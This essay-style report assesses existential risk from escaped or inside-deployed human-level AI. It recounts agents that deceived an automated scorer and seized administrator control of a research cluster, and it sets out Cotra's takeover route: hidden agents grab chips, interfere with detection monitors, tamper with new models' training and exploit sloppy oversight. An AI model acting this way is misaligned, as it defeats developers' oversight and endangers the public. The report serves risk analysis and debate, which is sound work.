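Karnofsky's account moves quickly from skill to resources and from resources to control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question those steps in *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence when judging AI's effects. Power depends heavily on tools, position and other people's cooperation. A mediocre general has more influence over an army than a brilliant stranger, because soldiers obey the general.

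On this view, people have many chances to stop an AI from gaining power, even if they can't be sure what it wants. They can give it only the access a task requires, keep records of what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try a system on less important work before trusting it with serious decisions, and adoption in the most safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay, they add that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies in their sense, and both had large effects that nobody foresaw.

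Their argument applies especially strongly to an escaped system, which has no official position. It also helps explain why a human-level opponent is so different from a superintelligent one. *Option control*, an essay about limiting what an AI can do, discusses the hypothesis that only another superintelligent AI could stop a superintelligent one from gaining a decisive advantage. Nothing similar is true of a human-level AI, because police officers, accountants and ordinary security software already stop people as clever as the escaped system, and they would have equally capable AIs to help them.

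However, AIs can also take access that nobody gave them. Nobody at OpenAI decided to give the July agents administrator control of a research cluster, but they got it anyway. AI companies are also the least cautious about adopting the new technology, and are handing their own research over to AI as fast as they can. If power comes from position, an AI inside one of those companies is much better placed to gain it than one that has escaped.

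### Why defenders with more AI might still lose

Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AIs. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument suits a company that sells such models, but it is not obviously wrong. If defenders have equally good AI and far more of it, they can do most of what an attacker does, on a larger scale.

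Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Attack is often easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them act.

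The lack of trust matters because defenders have to follow rules that attackers can ignore. An AI defending a city's water supply may find a flaw in a supplier's software and have to wait for the supplier to fix it, while a rogue AI that finds the flaw can use it at once. If copies of the rogue AI are running in a foreign data centre, the defender's owner has to ask that country's police for help. The rogue AI can lie, break into other people's computers and threaten staff. If defenders did the same, people would have a second group of AIs breaking the law.

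Having more AIs doesn't always make up for this. Suppose defenders have 99 times as much labour as an attacker and must guard 1,000 equally important targets. If the defenders spread their labour evenly and the attacker concentrates on one target, the attacker has about ten times as much labour there. This example exaggerates the attacker's advantage, since one repair to a common program can protect thousands of organisations, but it shows why a large majority of loyal AIs might still fail to prevent a disaster.

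Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The other options he describes are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct. Relying on such AGIs would mean giving up control voluntarily, and people could not correct them if they turned out to be unfriendly.

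Byrnes's argument is more convincing about destruction than about control. A system trying only to cause damage can choose a weak target and move on, but one trying to rule has to guard many places, which would give its opponents the advantage of attacking. It would face sabotage from people who know the buildings and from any AIs still working for them. Byrnes was also considering AGIs in general, some of them presumably far more capable than a skilled professional, so his case is weaker for human-level systems.

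### Staying inside instead of escaping

The critic in the 2024 debate thought that AIs of about human level, or slightly above, would be much more dangerous if they subverted important human institutions than if they lived as fugitives. While a few escaped copies struggled to survive, people would be deploying millions of other models, some of them to design better AI, and these models might also have harmful goals. One reply compared this argument to dismissing a snake bite because you are about to pull the pin from a hand grenade. The comparison is fair as a complaint about priorities, but the critic still seems right about which danger is greater.

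An AI that stays inside an AI company avoids most of the problems that limit an escaped one. An escaped AI would pay $26 million a year to rent 0.01% of the world's AI chips. A rogue deployment inside OpenAI could get the same number for free by taking 0.1% of the company's hardware, and the company would keep buying newer chips. The deployment would also be close to each new model as soon as training finished, so it wouldn't have to steal one from outside or wait months for an open one.

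The main weakness of an inside deployment is that one company owns all the machines it runs on. That company can stop every job at once, as seems to have happened by accident on 12 July, and can search its own servers without a foreign government's permission. An inside deployment therefore has to stay hidden from the people best placed to find it, whereas an escaped system can survive being discovered as long as nobody finds all of it.

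Cotra describes how an inside deployment might lead to a takeover. A group of perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents secretly gets a small share of the company's chips and interferes with the systems that would detect it. The agents try to recruit each new model the company builds, or tamper with its training data so that it will be loyal to them. Each new model makes the group better at hiding and growing. Because the company is trying to move as fast as possible, it keeps handing more of its work to AI, until the group in effect controls how the next systems are built. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems, and the group could use them to seize power by force.

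The agents' ordinary sloppiness would help hide all this. If an AI monitor missed something important or an AI investigator contradicted itself, staff would probably blame a routine mistake. Cotra admits that her own team was "totally not robust" to being misled by the model that did most of the team's reading.

### What Cotra does and does not predict

In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that the July incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover by this route. The figure, which Platformer and others quoted widely, was a comparison with the known cheating of six months earlier, not a probability. In the earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass, while in July more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to deceive a scorer. Cotra thought that if behaviour changed as much again, agents might try very hard to keep a secret deployment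 running inside their company.

Her only forecast with a date is that leading agents will probably be *able* to set up a persistent, hidden rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict that they would do it by then. She told Dwarkesh Podcast that the difficulty depends on each company's security, that agents might already be able to do it, and that a dramatic improvement in security could change her forecast. She called the later spiral into takeover plausible but gave no date or probability for it. She is also very unsure when AI will surpass experts at everything.

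Cotra thinks the most reassuring fact about the July agents is that they hardly considered people at all, and she did not claim they were plotting against humanity. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July acted so conspicuously that the security team quickly shut them down. But Cotra suspects this carelessness was specific to the situation. She thinks that if the agents had expected human inspectors instead of an automated scorer, they might have put the same effort into fooling people, since the same models understand people well enough to act as therapists. She therefore fears that people may never get a clearer warning than the July incident.

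Her 50% figure is less useful than the rest of her argument, because there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover and she was mainly measuring how the agents behaved and what they wanted rather than what they could do. The remaining half might be much harder than the first, since staying hidden for months while changing the training of several new models is a different kind of task from five days of hacking that nobody happened to stop.

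### What the critics say

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the story of rogue machines is a distraction. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI benefits when people attribute autonomy and intent to its models because it can then avoid responsibility. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are to be expected in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly.

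Others object to the way people describe the agents. Patel had written about three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, has criticised this human-like framing, the university reports. Lawfare warns about "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a company's grandest claims and so helps to advertise it, but does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

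Khlaaf's point about engineering is the most important of these. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents in July, they should also make a hidden deployment much harder to set up, so Cotra's route is not inevitable. Cotra largely agrees that the precautions were poor, and thinks competition forces companies to cut corners and will force them to cut more as development speeds up. The two differ mainly over whether companies will fix the problem in time. From May to July 2026, OpenAI staff repeatedly saw signs of trouble and let the tests continue, which supports Cotra's view.

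The argument about intent matters less. Patel replies that people can call the agents mere code, but that code still gained control of a cluster at OpenAI. A company that loses control of its training process has the same problem however it describes the cause.

OpenAI also stresses that its tests did not reflect the conditions in which customers use its models. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a product, but it doesn't weaken Cotra's argument, because the models that would carry out an inside takeover are internal prototypes.

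Platformer also quotes Patel as saying that the public evidence would be consistent with a hidden deployment having survived at OpenAI after 12 July. He doubted this had happened because otherwise "we'd see the fires from space by now". But agents trying to stay hidden would avoid causing such visible damage. A better reason for doubt is that the July agents made little effort to hide from people.

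The later steps of Cotra's route are the weakest. Every new model would have to join the group or fail to report it, even though developers change their training methods between models and sometimes drop one that misbehaves. The group would need to fool staff, outside auditors and any monitors built on other companies' models, possibly for years. Even then, it would control an AI company, not a country. A government that found out could seize the company's buildings, unless it already depended too heavily on the company's systems to do so.

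### What would make control permanent

Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years and then lost it. Human rulers lose power because they die, their heirs quarrel, their soldiers stop obeying, or a stronger rival arrives. For AI control to count as an existential catastrophe, it would have to survive all of these for as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted. If the yearly risk of losing power stays constant:

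chance of keeping control for a number of years = (1 − yearly chance of losing it)^(number of years)

A regime with a 1% yearly risk of losing power has an even chance of surviving for 69 years, which is longer than most dictatorships last. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk must be about 0.07%. For control to be permanent, the risk must keep falling as the regime gets older.

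AIs would have some advantages in holding power permanently. Copies don't age, so AI rulers could avoid struggles over succession. They could also watch people on a scale that no human police force could match. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. Chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents, or one for every 50 to 250 people on Earth. But surveillance on that scale would take nearly all of those chips, and surveillance did not save East Germany's government, which fell in 1989 after it decided not to fire on the crowds. AI rulers would need enforcers who always obeyed, probably very large numbers of robots.

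They would also need electricity, spare parts and new chips. As long as people provided these, people could refuse, and a strike at a few chip factories would slowly leave the regime short of chips. The AIs could use force to keep people working, as many human regimes have done. Forced labor can last a long time, but people could still resist by refusing to work unless machines could run the whole supply chain.

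If human-level AIs took control, the greatest threat to their rule would be better AI. Any laboratory they did not control might build a system that could defeat them, so they would have to stop or supervise AI research everywhere, including in countries with nuclear weapons. If they built the better AI themselves and failed to make it share their goals, it would take control from them, and people would be no better off.

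Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative. The case is even harder to make for human-level systems. They could conceivably seize a country, or make themselves so useful that nobody dared to remove them. But controlling the whole world indefinitely would take a robot workforce and a monopoly on advanced AI, and a system with both would probably no longer be human-level. A human-level system would therefore be most likely to cause a permanent loss of control by shaping the more capable AI that came after it, which it could do far more easily from inside a leading laboratory than from rented servers.

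## How the assumptions combine into a probability

People who disagree about the risk from an escaped AI usually disagree somewhat about several steps rather than completely about one. Their final estimates can still differ by a factor of nearly 100, because each estimate is the product of the probabilities of the steps.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that a full escape leads to existential catastrophe only if three things happen. The escaped system must keep running despite efforts to stop it, then gain power comparable to that of the governments and companies opposing it, and finally make people's loss permanent, through extinction or lasting control.

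chance of catastrophe = stays running × gains comparable power × makes the loss permanent

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Sceptic | Pessimist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays running | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Gains comparable power | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Makes the loss permanent | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.25% | 22.5% | 90 |

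The first step adds little to the gap, because many people on both sides accept that a capable system could be hard to eradicate. The middle step adds the most, because the sceptic expects the laboratories to stay ahead and defenders to use their better models, while the pessimist expects the system to steal those models or win over other AIs. On the last step, the sceptic doubts that any human-level system could rule forever, while the pessimist thinks a system that got that far would no longer be human-level.

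If the sceptic adopted only the pessimist's figure for the first step, the result would rise from 0.25% to 0.45%. Changing only the middle step would raise it to 2.5%, and changing only the last would raise it to 1.25%. Evidence on the middle step, whether an escaped system could gain comparable power, would therefore narrow the gap between their estimates the most.

### When the steps depend on each other

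If the sceptic and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average of their final figures, 0.25% and 22.5%, which is 11.4%. Averaging their figures at each step instead gives 70%, 27.5% and 30%, which multiply to 5.8%, about half the correct answer.

Averaging the estimates for each step separately gives the wrong answer because the steps are correlated. Careless companies and slow governments would make every step easier for the system, so a system that has passed the first two is probably in the pessimist's world. In this example, the probability that it is in that world rises from 50% at the start to 95% after two steps. The correct probabilities of passing the second and third steps, given that the system has passed the earlier ones, are therefore 34% and 48%.

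An escaped system might also cause an existential catastrophe without gaining comparable power of its own. It could make a pause in AI development impossible, so that a more capable AI arrives and takes over, or provoke a war from which civilisation never recovers. If such routes added one percentage point to each estimate, the pessimist's would barely change, but the sceptic's would become five times as large. Anyone who gives a very low estimate therefore has to be confident that they have thought of nearly every route.

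### If many systems escape

A 0.25% chance of catastrophe from one escape may sound tolerable, but there could be many escapes. If they are independent:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − chance per escape)^(number of escapes)

For 100 escapes at 0.25% each, this gives about 22%, almost the same as the pessimist's figure for a single escape.

The assumption that escapes are independent is doubtful, though, and could make the estimate too high or too low. Early escapes might provoke better defences. If each escape were 2% less dangerous than the one before, 100 escapes would carry a total risk of about 10%. But an early escape might reveal a weakness that many laboratories share, and other systems could exploit it before anyone repaired it. If each escape were 2% more dangerous than the one before, the total risk would be about 54%.

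One of the main disagreements between Nate Soares and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is whether people would learn from early disasters. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares describes the coronavirus pandemic as, in effect, a $10 trillion warning, and expects that it will not even end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replies that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans, and even to threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agrees that this might be enough, but thinks such a disaster is unlikely because few AIs could do that much harm without also being able to kill everyone.

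A human-level system might well be one of those few, which makes Carlsmith's reply more relevant here than for a superintelligence. But most escapes would be far less shocking than 50 million deaths and would probably provoke a much weaker response.

Repeated escapes also add less risk if the main uncertainty is about a fact that is the same for all of them. Suppose there is a 99% chance that no human-level system could ever gain comparable power, and that otherwise each escape has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. The first escape then carries a 0.25% risk, but 100 escapes together carry only about 1%, because further escapes add risk only if a human-level system could gain such power.

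### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most detailed estimate of this kind. It divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
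| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He considers such estimates lower bounds, since AI could seize power without all six steps happening. He also calls his numbers unstable. Low and high inputs gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

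The first two steps look much more likely in 2026 than they did in 2021. If we treat both as certain and keep the other figures unchanged, the combined probability is about 10%.

Carlsmith did not estimate the chance of catastrophe after an ordinary escape. None of his six steps is an escape, and the systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion. Multiplying the probabilities of his last two steps gives a 38% chance of catastrophe, but that figure assumes that AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, a hundred times as much as NotPetya. The chance after an ordinary escape should be much lower.

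### Whether more steps mean lower answers

Critics argue that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. They often cite Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore about a 2% chance of the nomination, which Trump went on to win. Yudkowsky notes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%.

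Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book on AI risk with Soares, says three habits make multi-step estimates too low. People don't adjust a step's probability enough when they assume the earlier steps have happened. They also overlook ways around a step, and they prefer middling probabilities, which soon become tiny when multiplied. Soares calculates that giving every step 50% produces 12.5% after three steps and about 1.5% after six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures.

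Soares's own estimates were far higher, at 77% with three steps and 69% with six. The difference suggests that the number of steps affected the estimates of even a critic of the method. Carlsmith also tried three steps and still got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so this is a weak test of whether the number of steps matters.

Carlsmith thinks some events do require many separate things to happen, for example being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after winning the lottery. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a similar argument, that a candidate who passes the first three stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas AI doom requires several controversial claims to be true. It replies that people can say they are assuming the earlier steps without changing their estimates for the later ones.

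The steps after an escape probably fall between these two cases. Weak defenders would help a system both stay running and gain power. But permanent control also depends on robots and factories, which have little to do with whether the police can find a rented server.

Commenters under Yudkowsky's post objected that calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without showing what is wrong with it. One recalled that the best participants in a large forecasting project used the method all the time. The sceptic's 0.25% in the worked example can't come from middling numbers alone, because three steps at 50% would give 12.5%. Someone who thinks 0.25% is too low has to argue that the 5% or the 10% is wrong.

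Listing many routes to disaster can create the opposite bias. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each combine to give a 64% chance of catastrophe.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They give four main answers:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
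- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AIs that want to.

Catastrophe then requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance of success gets a risk of 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. The pessimist's chance of failure is nine times the optimist's at each step and 6,561 times the optimist's overall. Cappelen and colleagues reject the optimist's figures and think the risk is at least 5%.

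This estimate covers all extremely powerful AI, escaped or not. Its definition of catastrophe includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes AI rule that allows people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. In this report, such rule would count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and people had not chosen it.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that humanity might survive in ways not on the list. For instance, several powerful AIs with different goals might hold each other in check without people controlling any of them. The survival method therefore tends to overestimate the risk, while Carlsmith's method tends to underestimate it by missing ways to fail. Dung suggests using the two estimates as upper and lower bounds. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept competing AIs as a fifth survival story,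 but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would reduce their estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%.

The two methods give valid bounds only if the probabilities for each step are right. Someone who overestimates the probability of every step in Carlsmith's list could produce a "lower bound" well above the true risk.

### What surveys and forecasts measure

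Many recent estimates are of p(doom), researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a September 2026 estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, of more than 10% for the next decade. His estimate covers extinction from any kind of AI, including AI far beyond human level that never had to escape.

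Axios collected other figures, including 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy. These are hard to compare because some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. That is closer to the catastrophe discussed here, but the quote gives no probability.

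Forecasters with good records have been less worried. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at about 1%, and subject experts put it at about 6%, compared with Toby Ord's estimate of 16%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record is only modest evidence of their accuracy on a question like this one.

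Opinion surveys instead measure how much risk people see or what they want done about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI, but people can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

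We can't convert any of these figures into a risk per escape. Assuming an escape has happened should raise the probability, but assuming the system is only human-level should lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that p(doom) figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Hinton also told CNN that such estimates are a wild guess. The criticism is right about precision. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gives an estimate to two decimal places but admits having no confidence that it is right. No full escape is known to have happened, so there can be no record of how often escaped AIs destroy humanity. But calling the risk negligible is also an estimate, and it rests on no better data. Carlsmith defends using numbers because they show disagreements more clearly than phrases such as "significant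 risk" do.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find out what might change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal new technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Much of the evidence that would persuade one group would therefore not persuade the other. The two groups also disagreed less about longer periods, so part of their dispute was about how soon AI would become dangerous.
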